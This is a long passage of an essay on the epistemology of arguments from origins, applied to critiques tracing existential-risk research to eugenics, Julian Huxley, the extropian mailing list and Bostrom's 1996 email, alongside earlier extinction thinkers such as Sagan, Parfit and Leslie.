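Using odds is a quicker way to get these results. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often the community would believe the claim if the claim were true, divided by how often it would believe the claim if the claim were false. A ratio of 2 gives odds of 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. A ratio of one half gives 1 to 18, or about 5 percent. A ratio of 1 leaves the chance at 10 percent.

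Someone who only counted errors would misjudge the communities in the top and middle rows. In the top row, nine-tenths of what the community believes is false, but nine-tenths of the claims were false to begin with, so its belief is not evidence either way. In the middle row, most of what the community believes is still false, yet its belief is real evidence that a claim is true.

Suppose a reader raised her estimate from 10 to 18 percent because she trusted the community, then learned that its members would have believed the claim whether or not it was true. She should return to 10. If she drops to 2 because the members also held repulsive views about race, she has overcorrected, unless those views made them more likely to believe this claim when it was false. I suspect that most bad arguments from origins fail because someone discovers that a source deserves no weight and treats the discovery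 as evidence for the opposite view.

A mailing list whose members enjoyed rejecting whatever professors thought might come close to fitting the bottom row. If professors are usually right about a subject, such contrarians will believe false claims about it more often than true ones. A critic would have to show that the extropians were like this about the claim in question, and their support for low taxes or cryonics isn't enough to show that.

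Strong independent evidence soon outweighs a belief's origin. Suppose a claim starts with a 10 percent probability, and an experiment in which the community had no part produces a result that is a hundred times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. That result alone raises the probability to about 92 percent. If the community's belief also counts against the claim, with a likelihood ratio of one half, the probability is still about 85 percent. This is why the Nazis' dislike of cigarettes doesn't matter when judging whether smoking is harmful. The amount of such evidence in existential-risk research will differ between viruses and superintelligent machines.

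Nobody can look up the real ratio for a mailing list, and the answer depends on how one describes the process. Klement notes that philosophers who define justification by reliable processes have trouble saying how broadly to describe a process. Someone's worry about AI might be described as the result of "believing what people on the extropian list believed" or of "reading an argument, looking for a flaw and not finding one". The second description might fit the same person, and it sounds far more reliable. A critic will prefer the first description and a defender the second. The fairest choice is probably the narrowest description for which there is a track record, such as "believing what the list's members predicted about computers". Their record on life extension would be less relevant.

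### When many people believe the same thing

Klement's most useful pattern for this dispute concerns arguments that treat the fact that people believe something as evidence for it. He imagines being sure that Athens will host the 2004 Olympics but not remembering how he learned it. He knows he doesn't form beliefs about the Olympics at random, so the best explanation is that he read it somewhere reliable, and he concludes that he is probably right.

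People use the same reasoning on larger questions. Nearly everyone seems to perceive the same tables and chairs, and the best explanation seems to be that the tables and chairs exist. People in different places share many moral intuitions, so perhaps they have all somehow noticed moral truths. Christians have long believed that the scriptures describe a real man, so perhaps he existed.

Each argument claims that the truth of a belief best explains why people hold it, so a critic can answer by offering a better explanation. Klement says a critic can reply to the argument from Christian tradition by suggesting that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief better. He claims only that this reply isn't a fallacy, not that it succeeds. Even if it succeeds, it removes one argument for Christianity and doesn't affect the others.

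The fear of AI often rests on the argument that many thoughtful people think advanced AI could kill everyone, so the idea must have some merit. A critic can fairly reply that they all got the idea from the same few essays. The defender offered people's beliefs as evidence, so the critic can ask how much weight those beliefs deserve without committing the genetic fallacy.

A shared source can make agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose a claim starts with a 10 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and three people believe it, each belief having a likelihood ratio of 2. If they reached it independently, the ratios multiply to 8, which raises the odds to 8 to 9 and the chance to about 47 percent. If all three copied a single source that has a ratio of 2, there is only one piece of evidence, and the chance is about 18 percent, as it would be with three hundred copyists.

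Real people usually fall between these cases, because they partly check what they copy. Suppose one person originates an idea and two others hear it from him and look for mistakes. If the idea is true, they keep it. If it is false, each has a one-in-five chance of noticing and giving it up. Each one's continued belief then contributes a likelihood ratio of 1.25, and the three people together bring the chance that the idea is true to about 26 percent. A researcher who first met the argument on LessWrong and then spent five years trying to refute it should count for more than someone who read it there and agreed.

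Independence also has little to do with whether people know each other, since strangers can take an idea from the same novel and friends can reach it through different experiments. To count how many people came to worry about AI independently, somebody has to trace how each of them got there.

The same way of counting sources applies to critics. *Whose Safety?*, for example, cites Gebru and Torres for its claim about the eugenic roots of AI safety, so the two papers count as one source on that point, however many later papers cite both.

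### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because the process that produced it doesn't track the truth. It needs two premises. The first is a historical or psychological claim about where the belief came from, and the second is that this source would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Boudry calls such a source an "off-track process", a term borrowed from the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane.

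In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) examined arguments of this sort about ethics. Some philosophers say that we care more about our own children than about strangers because evolution favoured parents who did, and that this preference is therefore no evidence of what we owe to anyone. Peter Singer, whose arguments about poverty influenced effective altruism, has argued similarly against intuitions that conflict with an impartial ethics. People who accept such arguments when they support impartiality can hardly object in principle to questions about where longtermism came from.

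But Kahane thinks these arguments face serious obstacles, two of which matter here. First, they require an objective truth about value that our beliefs can get wrong. A critic may say that the extropians' hope of filling the galaxy with posthuman minds came from science fiction and didn't track what is really good. That objection only makes sense if some things are good regardless of what anybody wants. A critic who thinks values are just attitudes can still dislike the extropians' hope and argue that it does harm, but can't object that it fails to track the truth.

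The other obstacle is that the argument is hard to confine to its intended targets. Evolution presumably also shaped our belief that suffering is bad. If that kind of origin is enough to discredit a preference for one's own children, it seems to discredit nearly everything else we value, including whatever the philosopher hoped to put in its place. Kahane concludes that if evolutionary debunking works at all, it will radically change our outlook on value, which is much more than people who use it against selected beliefs intend.

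Debunking arguments also don't depend on the particular origin they cite. *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* quotes several philosophers who say that the evolutionary part of these arguments is dispensable, because any explanation of our moral beliefs that doesn't presuppose their truth would work as well. By that reasoning, a critic who wants to show that a belief about machines is unjustified gains nothing by citing eugenics rather than a childhood spent reading Isaac Asimov. Eugenics is shameful and reading Asimov isn't, but that difference doesn't show which influence is more likely to produce false beliefs.

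The details of an origin can still matter, as that paper's subtitle states, because different biases produce different mistakes. A love of science fiction might lead someone to expect intelligent machines too soon, while a eugenic outlook might lead someone to overestimate the extent to which intelligence is a single inherited quantity and the world's future depends on who has it. So a critic who cites eugenics should look for mistakes about intelligence and heredity.

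A belief's origin can also put someone in a better position to know whether it is true. Silva (2016) points out that learning where a belief came from sometimes makes people more justified in holding it. *Not So Irrelevant* takes up standpoint epistemology, which holds that a person's social position can help her get certain things right. Black women who have been misidentified by face-recognition software may notice failures that its designers missed. Programmers who spent the 1990s arguing about machine intelligence may likewise have noticed dangers before most professors did. This doesn't make either group right about everything, but it would be odd to count every social influence on a belief against it.

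### The worry that every belief has a history

In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. Years later he noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from sentences that are true because of how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he seemed to believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think it sound.

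Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, starts from his case. She defines an irrelevant influence as something that has affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Everyone has many beliefs shaped this way, so nobody would be justified in believing much if irrelevant influences were always a problem. But if they never were, a person who discovered that a hypnotist had given her a belief could go on holding it as before.

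Her solution depends on a thought experiment. A woman watches a short video, reads some data about whether pets help chronically ill patients, and becomes convinced that they do. The experimenters then write to tell her that half the participants saw a video with hidden messages that primed them to read the data in a particular way, and that all of them came to believe what the messages suggested. They won't say which half she was in.

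Someone who gets this letter can't reasonably reply, "Pets do help, and I believe they do, so I must have been in the lucky group." She has evidence of an even chance that something distorted her judgement, and she can't dismiss it by relying on that same judgement. The experimenter could have been primed too, as anyone could, but has no evidence of it. For Vavova, the difference is between an error that is merely possible and one we have been given reason to think probable.

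Vavova argues that people should become less confident, or otherwise adjust, to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means without relying on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter principle, under which people would have to revise unless they had independent reason to think they were *not* mistaken. That principle would lead to scepticism, since nobody can prove that her whole mind works properly without relying on that mind. White had objected to independence requirements for this reason, and thought we must sometimes trust our own reasoning. Vavova replies that we can keep the modest principle without accepting the stricter one.

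A researcher might work on AI risk because a friend gave her Yudkowsky's essays when she was nineteen. If the friend had given her a book about the oceans, she might be a marine biologist with no opinion about AI. On Vavova's principle, this doesn't show that she is mistaken, because a lucky accident can lead someone to a true belief. She would have reason to doubt her belief if she learned that people who read those essays tend to adopt Yudkowsky's views even on subjects where he has turned out to be wrong. Vavova describes a similar "guru effect", in which students fall under the influence of a charismatic teacher, and supposes for the sake of argument that it might be stronger in small, concentrated communities. SL4 was such a community, and one could study whether it had a guru effect without settling any question about AI.

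Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, but their students reached opposite conclusions. One of the two was therefore leading students astray, and he had no independent reason to think it was the one he hadn't attended. Vavova concludes that he should have become less confident. Now suppose two university departments train equally good computer scientists, but most students in one come to fear human extinction from AI while most in the other come to dismiss the idea. By the same reasoning, both groups should lose some confidence in their views.

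People on both sides will deny that the departments are equally good. They can do so only on grounds that don't depend on who is right about extinction, such as which department better predicted what AI systems would be able to do five years later. They can't argue that the other department must be worse because it gets AI wrong.

Some philosophers reply that two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. One might care more about how simple a theory is, and the other about how much it explains. This reply has some merit in the case of AI, since nobody has observed a superintelligent machine. Vavova accepts that it may be right, but points out that a person can still fail by her own standards. If she values consistency and learns that her friends' approval has led her to accept two contradictory claims, she has a reason to worry, whatever standards other people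 hold.

An uncomfortable consequence of Vavova's principle is that it doesn't tell people to revise a belief when everything else they think rests on it. She imagines a Cohen whose beliefs form an upside-down pyramid, with the analytic/synthetic distinction at the bottom. If he set that belief aside, he would have nothing left to judge it with. The same seems to hold for a cult member who has derived her whole view of the world from a single doctrine. Perhaps no principle can help such a person from the inside. Fortunately, few people are in that state. Even a researcher who has absorbed all of what Brennan describes as Silicon Valley's unstated outlook can still notice when the date given for a predicted event has passed without it happening.

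The objection that origins threaten every belief therefore works against anyone who says a belief is suspect simply because it has a history, but not against a critic who can give evidence that a particular distortion affected particular people. Philosophers' beliefs can be questioned in the same way, so a critic who relies on philosophers to expose the extropians should expect to be asked where the philosophers got their ideas. *The Archimedean Urge* (Srinivasan 2015) begins with Aristophanes making fun of Socrates, and with the old suspicion that philosophy itself is only nonsense in the service of human desires.

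### What a concept does for its users

Some genealogies examine what a concept does for the people who use it, rather than whether a belief is justified. In the early twentieth century, officials in several countries classed people as "feeble-minded" and then locked them up or sterilised them. Many were simply poor, or had children outside marriage. A historian who shows what the concept enabled officials to do gives us a good reason to drop it.

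Amia Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, calls the fear that our ideas won't survive the discovery of their origins "genealogical anxiety". She finds it in thinkers from the earliest Greek critics of the gods to modern evolutionary debunkers of morality. She doubts that genealogical criticism works best as an attack on the justification of our beliefs or the aptness of our concepts. Her alternative, worldmaking, is based on the idea that our ways of describing the world help shape it. She argues that a genealogy can show us how those descriptions have shaped the world and how we might change that.

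Examining what a concept does can also improve its standing. Bernard Williams did this for truthfulness in his 2002 book *Truth and Truthfulness*. He imagined a simple society whose members need to share information because nobody can be everywhere. Someone up a tree can see a leopard that the people below can't, and they need her to look carefully and report honestly. If people told the truth only when it benefited them, nobody could rely on anyone else, so the arrangement works only if people value truthfulness for its own sake. A reader of this story can go on valuing honesty, and may value it more. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who has since developed the method, calls such stories pragmatic genealogies. They are often partly invented, because their purpose is to identify a need that a concept meets, regardless of who first met it.

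We can tell a similar story about existential risk. Societies mostly learn about danger from disasters. When a bridge falls down, engineers write a better design code. People who acquire weapons that could kill everyone can't learn this way, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. They need a concept for disasters that allow no second attempt, so that they will work to prevent something that has never happened. This gives anyone who lives with nuclear weapons a reason to want the concept, or at least the part that concerns extinction, even if they have never read *Extropy* magazine.

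The part about losing humanity's potential has a different function, which is to let people compare disasters by the futures they would rule out. If those futures are big enough, a tiny change in the chance of reaching them can outweigh any amount of present suffering. This is useful to anyone who wants to think about the long run, but it might also be useful to a company that would rather discuss the distant future than how it treats the people who label its data. Gebru and Torres describe this kind of use when they complain that AI builders use the language of safety to evade accountability. One could test their complaint, without referring to eugenics, by looking at what companies say when regulators ask about present harms.

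Usefulness is a limited defence of a concept, because a useful belief can be false. Parents may find it useful for their children to believe that a monster lives in a deep pond, even though none does. Similarly, explaining why people need the concept of existential risk doesn't show how likely any particular disaster is. It also matters who finds a concept useful, since the label "feeble-minded" was useful to the officials who applied it.

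A concept also doesn't fail just because nobody can tell a vindicating story about it. *Vindicating Reasons* argues that such a story may be able to offer only reasons available to people who don't yet hold the belief or value, and that some good reasons may not be available to them. Someone who loves a piece of music may hear reasons to love it that nobody could explain to a person who had never cared for music. Someone who already cares whether humanity survives may likewise have reasons that nobody could explain to a person who doesn't.

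### Questions to ask of an argument from origins

A reader who meets one of these arguments, from a critic or a defender, can ask:

1. What does it conclude? A historian who wants an institution to acknowledge its past doesn't need to show that anyone's beliefs are unreliable. A critic who says that AI won't kill us does need to, and needs a good deal more besides.
2. Who holds the belief, and did they get it from this source? Thousands of people now work on existential risk, and the answer may be yes for some and no for others in the same office.
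3. Would people from this source have believed the claim just as readily if it were false? Being cruel, rich or odd doesn't settle this. Having rejected true claims of the same kind before is much better evidence.
4. What other reasons do they have? If the same small group also selected the arguments and published the studies, then those reasons may not be as independent as they look.
5. Did somebody else bring up the origin first? When a defender cites the number or brilliance of the believers, a critic may ask where they got the idea without committing any fallacy.
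6. Would the argument work equally well against the person making it? An anthropologist may fear AI less because of where she went to graduate school. If that doesn't trouble her, she should be able to say what is worse about having learned to fear it from a mailing list.
7. What do people use the concept for now? They may have put a concept with ugly beginnings to good use, or the reverse, and nobody can find out which by reading only the oldest documents.

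## Checking the historical record

Critics and defenders of existential-risk research both make claims about who took which idea from whom, but these claims are hard to prove. Two writers may have similar ideas because one read the other, both read a third, or they reached the same idea independently while working on the same problem.

Quentin Skinner, a Cambridge historian of political thought, argued in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969) that nobody can understand an old text just by reading it closely. The reader also has to work out what its author could have been trying to do by writing it, at that date and for that audience. Skinner accused most of his colleagues of ignoring this. He was thinking of scholars of Hobbes and Locke, but his warnings also apply to people reading old mailing lists.

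### Skinner's warnings

In the fourteenth century, Marsilius of Padua remarked on the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars, who know the doctrine of the separation of powers from the American constitution, argued about whether he had founded it. Skinner thought the debate was meaningless. The doctrine grew out of a theory about how the Roman Republic became an empire, and nobody proposed that theory until some two centuries after Marsilius died. His remarks came from Aristotle and weren't about political freedom.

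Skinner was equally critical of historians who praise a writer for "anticipating" a later one. Locke can't have meant to anticipate Berkeley, since he had no idea what Berkeley was going to say. Julian Huxley can't have meant to anticipate mind uploading either, though someone who already knows about it will find hints of it in his essays on transhumanism. Defenders of existential-risk research make the same mistake if they describe Bertrand Russell as an early member of the field.

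Another mistake is to assume that everything a person wrote is consistent. Locke defended a markedly authoritarian politics in his early work and became the liberal of the textbooks only in his fifties. As Skinner put it, "Locke at thirty is evidently not yet 'Locke'". Historians tend to explain contradictions away, when the simplest explanation is that the writer contradicted himself or changed his mind. Anyone who treats Nick Bostrom's list messages, papers and public statements, which span nearly thirty years, as one body of thought risks making the same mistake.

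Skinner's third complaint was that people use the same word with different intentions, so a historian who follows a word through the centuries may not be following a single idea. He concluded that nobody can write the history of an idea, only the history of the people who used it and what they were doing with it. This seems too strong, and Knight (2012) has defended the older practice of tracing "unit-ideas", small components of thought that recur in different systems. A critic of existential-risk research can trace an idea through several generations without settling that dispute, as long as she checks that it is still the same idea each time somebody picks it up.

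### What it takes to show influence

Historians have two main kinds of evidence that one thinker influenced another, the later thinker's own word and similarities between the two. Skinner (1966), in *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, was suspicious of both. A thinker who says that a famous author influenced him may have got the ideas second-hand, or may be naming that author to impress people or to hide a less respectable source. A historian who hears "echoes" of Hobbes in Locke has only reported that Locke reminds him of Hobbes. If he had read more of their contemporaries, some of them might have reminded him of Hobbes even more.

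By 1969 Skinner was prepared to allow talk of influence under three conditions, which Carvalho (2023), in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, sets out roughly as follows:

1. The later writer studied the earlier writer's work, and their doctrines are really similar.
2. The later writer couldn't have found the doctrine in anybody else.
3. The similarity is very unlikely to be chance, meaning that the later writer couldn't have come up with the doctrine alone.

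Skinner thought that the supposed influences of Hobbes on Locke and of Bolingbroke on Burke both failed this test. Carvalho points out that Skinner gave no example of a claim that passed, and that he doubted whether anyone could ever meet the third condition. The historian Francis Oakley complained that the conditions were paralysing. His complaint is fair, because a test that every claim fails can't distinguish good claims from bad ones.

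Carvalho's criteria are a little easier to meet, and he gives an example that meets them. In 1767 Catherine the Great issued instructions for a new Russian code of laws, and at least 245 of their 526 articles came from Montesquieu. She had been reading him since 1754, and in 1765 she told the philosopher d'Alembert that she had "pillaged" him without naming him. Copying on that scale, together with known reading and a confession, is about as strong as evidence of influence gets. Citation is weaker evidence, membership of the same circle is weaker still, and resemblance alone is hardly evidence.

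Catherine the Great took only what she wanted from Montesquieu. Carvalho says that she read him for help in reforming Russia, which had nothing to do with why he wrote. So proof that one thinker influenced another isn't proof that the second adopted the first's purposes or attitudes. According to Browning (2010), in *Agency and Influence in the History of Political Thought*, the political theorist Conal Condren objected to the whole notion of influence on similar grounds. He thought it failed to respect the agency of thinkers, although other theorists have supported the notion.

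### From eugenics to Huxley, and from Huxley to the extropians

Critics trace a line from eugenics through Huxley to the extropian mailing list. Nobody seriously disputes that Huxley was a eugenicist. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 1946, as the first head of UNESCO, he wrote that a radical eugenic policy was politically impossible for the time being but that the organisation should help make the unthinkable thinkable. In *The eugenicist of UNESCO*, Bernhardt-Radu asks why Huxley believed eugenics was the key to a more harmonious world.

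According to Globaia's digest of Gebru and Torres's paper, Huxley developed transhumanism "while serving as president" of the Eugenics Society. But his best-known essay on transhumanism appeared in 1957, two years before he became president, and *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) traces his use of the word to a 1951 lecture. The error doesn't weaken the critics' argument much, since he had already been a eugenicist for decades by then.

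Many accounts, including Bostrom's history of the movement, make the opposite mistake and trace the word "transhumanism" to a book Huxley published in 1927. The error suggests that transhumanists were repeating a story about Huxley without checking his work, though scholars outside the movement have repeated it too.

Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, describes Huxley's transhumanism as an attempt at a "religion for the future". Huxley wanted to combine the humanist belief that people have a core potential with the evolutionary view that the species is unfinished. In the 1951 lecture he spoke of humanity overcoming its limitations and of "self-transformation", which is also the name of one of Max More's extropian principles. In the 1957 essay he asked for quality of people rather than quantity, which sounds much more like the Eugenics Society.

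The doctrines are similar in an important way, but they differ on the role of government. Huxley believed in planning, and in 1934 he published a book called *If I Were Dictator*. He expected governments and international bodies to guide human evolution on behalf of the species. The early extropians wanted governments to leave them alone, and would presumably have objected to UNESCO taking any position on their genes.

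It is harder to show that the founders of extropianism had read Huxley. In April 1998, ten years after the first issue of *Extropy*, Quinn (1998), in *The first transhumanist*, asked the list whether anyone was familiar with Huxley's writing. Quinn thought Huxley had coined the term "transhumance". The novelist Damien Broderick replied the next day that transhumance means moving livestock to a different region every season.

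If Huxley had been one of the movement's standard authors, a member would probably not have introduced him to the others as a discovery. But this is one exchange between two subscribers, neither of whom was a founder. Max More might have read Huxley as a student without mentioning it. To settle the question, a historian would search the first few years of *Extropy* for citations of Huxley and ask More what he had read and when.

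Skinner's second condition is a bigger obstacle. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary (FM-2030) had written and lectured about "transhumans" for years, and in 1989 he published a book in which he asked readers whether they were already transhumans. Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics, had used similar language in 1972. More was signing up for cryonic preservation and had every reason to know this literature. The word itself isn't hard to invent, either. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* finds it in evolutionary writing from the 1930s onwards, so more than one person had coined it.

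The documented link is that transhumanists later adopted Huxley. *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, a web page by admirers, credits him with the term but dates transhumanism "in the modern sense" to More and his colleagues. *Julian Huxley*, a profile on a Mormon transhumanist site, says his vision "resonates naturally" with the Mormon doctrine of eternal progression. Mormons held that doctrine before Huxley was born, so the resemblance does not show that they got it from him.

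Skinner distrusted this kind of self-description, because the transhumanists stood to gain respectability from it. A movement known mainly for cryonics could point to a knighted biologist who had run a United Nations agency. Critics then accepted the transhumanists' claim that he was their intellectual forebear and asked what else he had believed.

The evidence so far therefore suggests that the extropians claimed Huxley as a forerunner rather than getting their ideas from him. This doesn't clear them of racism, since some of them ranked races by intelligence on their own mailing list. They could have picked up those views elsewhere. *The Bell Curve*, a bestseller by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray that discussed race and IQ, had come out in 1994. A critic looking for the source of the list's racism would probably learn more from popular books of the 1990s than from the Eugenics Society's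 records.

### Bostrom's message of 1996

Bostrom was a 23-year-old postgraduate student in London when he sent the message that critics quote most often. Members of the list were discussing whether it was wise to state one's views offensively. Bostrom wrote that he enjoyed blunt statements, and the more repugnant the better, provided they were correct. His example was the statement that black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he thought it was true, but that he meant it as a claim about average IQ and might be mistaken. He added that most people would hear it as an expression of hatred, and he used a racial slur to spell out what they would hear. He denied disliking black people. He wrote that he and many others on the list would appreciate this way of talking, but warned that it might not work on outsiders.

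In January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material, Bostrom published the message himself with an apology. He called the message disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and said he had apologised for it within a day in 1996. He attributed differences in cognitive ability partly to unequal access to education, food and health care. He said he would leave the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups to people who knew more, because it wasn't his field. He also denied supporting eugenics as people commonly understand the term.

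Torres's complaint that Bostrom never withdrew the claim itself is a little unfair if read literally, because Bostrom repudiated the whole email, which included the claim. But he then raised the question of genes himself and declined to answer it. Someone who had come to think the claim was false could have said so in one sentence, and many readers noticed that he didn't. Still, refusing to give an opinion isn't the same as holding the worst one. The apology is good evidence of what Bostrom was willing to say in public in 2023, but not of what he privately believed.

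The words "then or now" raise a different problem, because in 1996 he wrote that he thought the sentence was true. Historians generally trust what a person wrote at the time over what he says about it 26 years later with his job at stake, and in 1996 he had no obvious reason to pretend. The message was partly meant to provoke, which is some reason to discount it, but he explained quite soberly what he meant by the sentence.

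The University of Oxford condemned the views in the message and opened an investigation. In August 2023 Bostrom reported that the university had written to him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. This is Bostrom's own account, and an employer's inquiry decides whether to discipline a member of staff, so its result doesn't bind historians. The later closure of his institute isn't evidence of what Oxford concluded either, because by the institute's account its parent faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020, well before the email came to light.

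The most interesting evidence about the list in the message is Bostrom's remark that many subscribers would appreciate such talk. He knew his audience and was in effect reporting on it, and anyone can check his report against the replies and what the same subscribers wrote in other threads. The message alone is not enough, because people who search almost any large archive for its worst contents will find something dreadful. If one message in ten thousand was vile, an archive of 50,000 would contain about five, and a reader who saw only those five would get a very misleading idea of the list. To find out how common such views were, somebody would have to read a random sample of messages, or every message in the threads where race came up.

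Skinner had a related worry about histories that consist of famous names. He argued that the qualities that make someone a good illustration in a philosophical picture make him the worst one in a historical picture, because he isn't typical. Bostrom became one of the most prominent people ever to post on the list. His prominence is why the email matters to people now, and it is also a reason not to treat him as typical of the subscribers.

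The email is very limited as direct evidence about existential-risk research, because hardly anybody who entered the field between 2005 and 2022 had read it. It could still help explain something they did read. A critic might argue that the man who listed "dysgenic pressures" as an existential risk in 2002 had ranked races by IQ in 1996, and that the email shows what he had in mind. This is a reasonable use of a private document, though the 2002 passage doesn't mention race.

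The reactions in 2023 are better evidence of what the field is like now. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words without qualification. People argued for weeks on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether the apology was good enough and whether the condemnation was too harsh. Those arguments are public, and the people who took part are still around.

### The field's other ancestors

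The extropians weren't the first people to worry about human extinction. In an interview with Torres, Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, suggested that intellectuals must have discussed extinction in connection with nuclear war. Torres agreed, adding that in the second half of the twentieth century some had even argued that extinction would be bad because it would prevent all future progress and happiness. But Torres said that this argument "was never formalized" and that the emphasis was on everybody dying, whereas Bostrom's concept put the lost potential first.

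The reply is useful because it makes a specific claim about what the field got from transhumanism, which anyone can check against the older texts.

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell released a manifesto in London that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. The year before, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had spread much further than the bomb's designers expected. The signatories warned that a war with such weapons might put an end to the human race, and asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully. This fits Torres's description, since most of the manifesto is about people dying. But the signatories also briefly mentioned the future that would be lost, writing near the end that "continual progress in happiness, knowledge, and wisdom" lay ahead if people chose it.

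Jonathan Schell, a writer for the *New Yorker*, wrote about human extinction at length in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He thought that the loss of everyone who would never be born was a separate evil from the deaths of everyone alive, and harder to grasp because nobody would be left to mourn.

The following year five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the land. This effect, which they called nuclear winter, meant that a war might kill people in countries where no bomb had fallen. Sagan then estimated how many future people would never live if humanity went extinct. Assuming a steady population of around five billion, lifespans of a hundred years and a species that lasted ten million years, he arrived at some 500 trillion people still to come. By that measure, he wrote,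 the stakes in extinction were a million times greater than in a nuclear war that killed "only" hundreds of millions.

Sagan made the lost-potential argument with numbers in *Foreign Affairs* nearly twenty years before Bostrom's paper. Torres is right that the older writers mostly emphasized other things, but "never formalized" is hard to reconcile with Sagan's calculation.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit made the argument more carefully in the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the survivors of the first war could carry it on for a very long time.

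None of these people's arguments depended on posthumans. Sagan's 500 trillion future people were ordinary humans with ordinary lifespans. Bostrom and the transhumanists added a much larger future that included digital minds, and the idea that humanity could survive and still lose nearly everything of value by failing to develop further. Torres's claim holds up better for that idea than for lost potential in general.

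Among the intellectual ancestors of existential-risk research, the Canadian philosopher John Leslie has the best-documented connection to the field. In *The End of the World* (1996) he surveyed threats from asteroids to artificial intelligence and put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 30 percent. He also defended the "doomsday argument", which says that we should be surprised to find ourselves among the very first humans, and should therefore take more seriously the possibility that there won't be many more. Bostrom wrote his doctoral thesis on reasoning of this kind, argued with Leslie in print, and cited Leslie's book in his 2002 paper on existential risks, which is stronger evidence of a connection than critics have for Huxley and More.

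The claim that Leslie influenced Bostrom doesn't meet Skinner's second condition, though, because Bostrom could have found similar worries on the extropian list. He obviously read the list, and people there had been discussing the dangers of tiny self-copying machines for years. Both routes are well documented. The evidence supports saying that the concept of existential risk came partly from transhumanism and partly from academic philosophy, but there is no sound way to work out how much came from each.

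Martin Rees's book *Our Final Century*, in which he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100, came out in 2003, a year after Bostrom's paper. It therefore can't be a source of the concept of existential risk, though it could be a source of the Cambridge centre that Rees later helped to found. Nuclear-winter research also has separate origins. Owen Toon, one of the five scientists who published the 1983 study, was still publishing on the subject nearly forty years later, with colleagues who got their methods from climate modelling.

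Two book-length histories go back much further. In *X-Risk* (2020), Thomas Moynihan argues that for most of history people could imagine the end of the world but not the extinction of humanity. A biblical apocalypse has a purpose, because God judges everyone and justice is done, whereas extinction is pointless and leaves a universe with nobody in it to care. Moynihan thinks people could grasp this only after they had learned, through the Enlightenment, that nature doesn't safeguard human values. Torres covers much of the same history in *Human Extinction* (2023), but divides it by what people thought could kill them. One turning point was in the 1850s, when physicists realised that the Earth must eventually become too cold to live on, and another was the hydrogen bomb.

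Moynihan had worked with Bostrom's institute and admires the tradition he describes, while Torres had become the field's best-known critic. Despite these different sympathies, they agree that serious thought about extinction is much older than transhumanism, so it is probably true. Skinner would have disliked Moynihan's subtitle, *How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction*, because it implies that the idea existed before anyone thought of it. Mary Shelley, for example, wasn't trying to contribute to a research programme when she wrote her 1826 novel about the last man alive. But Moynihan can answer part of this complaint, since much of his book is about why earlier writers couldn't have meant what we mean.

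Torres also wrote a short history of the field with SJ Beard, a researcher at the Cambridge centre. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2020) describes three waves of research. The first rested on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook. The second grew out of longtermism and effective altruism. The third came from contact with other disciplines, such as disaster studies and environmental science. Torres therefore acknowledged in 2020 that part of the field had other origins. A critic who now applies the genealogy to the whole field should account for the third wave.

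### Picking the ancestor that suits

Existential-risk research has so many ancestors that people can pick the one that suits their case, such as Huxley for a critic or Einstein for a defender. Carvalho describes a similar quarrel in the early 1900s over the origins of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. The German jurist Georg Jellinek claimed that it came from the American bills of rights, and through them from the Reformation, which made its origins German. The French political scientist Émile Boutmy credited Rousseau and the French Enlightenment instead. Each compared texts and found the similarities he needed. Boutmy suggested that Jellinek had been unconsciously influenced by a wish to find a German source, and Jellinek answered that he cared only about the truth. Historians now think that the Declaration came out of many compromises and had no single source.

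Even the respectable ancestors of existential-risk research have links to eugenics. Hermann Muller, a geneticist who signed the manifesto with Russell and Einstein, had proposed in the 1930s to improve the species by inseminating women with the sperm of outstanding men. He was also a friend of Huxley's. A critic could use Muller to draw a line from eugenics to existential-risk research that includes no transhumanists. It would be a terrible argument, since nothing in the manifesto depends on Muller's views on eugenics, but it has the same form as the argument through Huxley.

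Finding a eugenicist among a field's intellectual ancestors means little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that every thinker draws on five earlier ones. Three steps back, a founder of any field has 125 intellectual ancestors, if none of them overlap. If only one in fifty of them supported eugenics, the chance of finding at least one eugenicist would still be about 92 percent. The real share of educated people who supported eugenics in the early twentieth century was surely higher. A critic will therefore nearly always find one, whether or not the field inherited anything from that person, so the discovery should hardly change anyone's mind, and neither should a defender's discovery of a Nobel laureate among the same ancestors.

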